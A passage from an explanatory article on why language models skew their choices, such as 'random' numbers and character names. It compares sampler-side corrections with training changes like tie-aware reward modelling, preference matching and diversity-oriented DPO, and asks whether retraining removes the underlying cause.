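| 2 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 2.6 to 1 | 73% |
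| 10 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

These figures leave out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose it contains 100,000 irrelevant tokens with a probability of 10⁻¹² each. Together they are negligible at temperature 1, but they would have 8 percent of the probability at temperature 2 and 99 percent at temperature 4. The model would produce nonsense long before the two answers were almost equally likely. A top-p cutoff can remove the irrelevant tokens, but at temperature 1 a cutoff of 0.95 would also remove the second answer.

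The sampler can also ban a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, which reduces its probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion. Qwen3-4B gives 17 a probability of 0.98 when choosing a number from 1 to 30. Banning 17 would scale up the remaining 0.02 to 1, but any preferences among the other 29 numbers would remain. If a model writes each digit as a separate token, banning "7" to prevent 17 would also rule out 7 and 27. Paech and colleagues' *Antislop* sampler works on whole phrases, blocking a listed phrase when it comes up and sampling again.

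When a model's probabilities are available, Ansari recommends rescaling them over the valid answers and sampling from the result. This guarantees a valid answer but leaves the skew in place, so Qwen3-4B would still answer 17 about 98 percent of the time. Giving the valid answers equal probabilities would remove the skew, but the sampler would then just be an external generator.

### Change the training

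Developers could let raters record ties instead of forcing them to choose. If d is the reward for 7 minus the reward for 4, and a tie counts as half a win for each, the reward model's loss on the pair is

−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is lowest when d is zero. Recording ties therefore avoids the accidental reward gaps that forced choices can leave. It wouldn't undo a skew from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though, because the usual KL penalty preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers. It also wouldn't help if raters thought 7 sounded more natural than 4 and so didn't mark a tie.

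Preference matching, proposed by Xiao and colleagues as a remedy for preference collapse, can remove an existing skew in principle. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, so training maximizes

Σ P(y) r(y) − Σ P(y) ln P(y)

The optimum is P(y) = exp(r(y)) / Z, which doesn't depend on the SFT model. Answers with equal rewards get equal probabilities, even if the SFT model strongly favoured one. If 60 percent of raters prefer tea to coffee, a model choosing between the two should suggest tea 60 percent of the time.

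The formula gives some probability to every possible string, and most strings are nonsense, so Xiao and colleagues apply the bonus only to replies that resemble natural language. They measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences, where zero would be a perfect match. Preference matching lowered it from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Even a perfect match would reproduce any bias in the reward model.

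*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the DPO method but changes how it selects the pairs. It samples several answers to a prompt and splits them at a reward threshold. The chosen answer is the most unusual one above the threshold, and the rejected answer is the least unusual one below it. Suppose a request for a number produces eight 7s, one 4 and one refusal. If only the refusal falls below the threshold, the pair favours 4 over the refusal, which makes 4 more likely without directly penalizing 7.

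*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies DPO to sets of answers, preferring sets with varied wording over repetitive ones. The varied answers all mean the same thing, so this would change how a model phrases an answer more than which number it picks.

Other training methods give the user a control for variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses reinforcement learning with special tokens that set which mode the model answers in. *PRISM* (2026) trains a similar control and reports that it preserves variety during later reinforcement learning on maths and code, where models that start from standard SFT collapse. If a program picks the setting at random, these methods also get some of their randomness from outside the model.

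### Is the cause gone too?

Correcting the output doesn't show that the cause in training is gone. Prompts, samplers and external generators leave the model's parameters unchanged, so the skew returns when the user stops using them.

Retraining changes the parameters, but it may fix only the habits it targets. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 3 27B that had gone through *Antislop* training. When it named characters freely, its collision probability was 4.4 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for the ordinary version. Elara was no longer among its three most common names, but Tiber was still the most common. The trained version also repeated its English sentence openings about half as often, but its most common Spanish opening was as frequent as before.

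To find out whether the cause is gone, a developer has to turn off any correction and test choices that the retraining didn't target. If the suspected cause is a reward model that favours 7, the developer also has to recheck its scores for 7 and 4. Even if the current model chooses evenly, a reward model that still favours 7 could produce the same skew in the next model trained with it.
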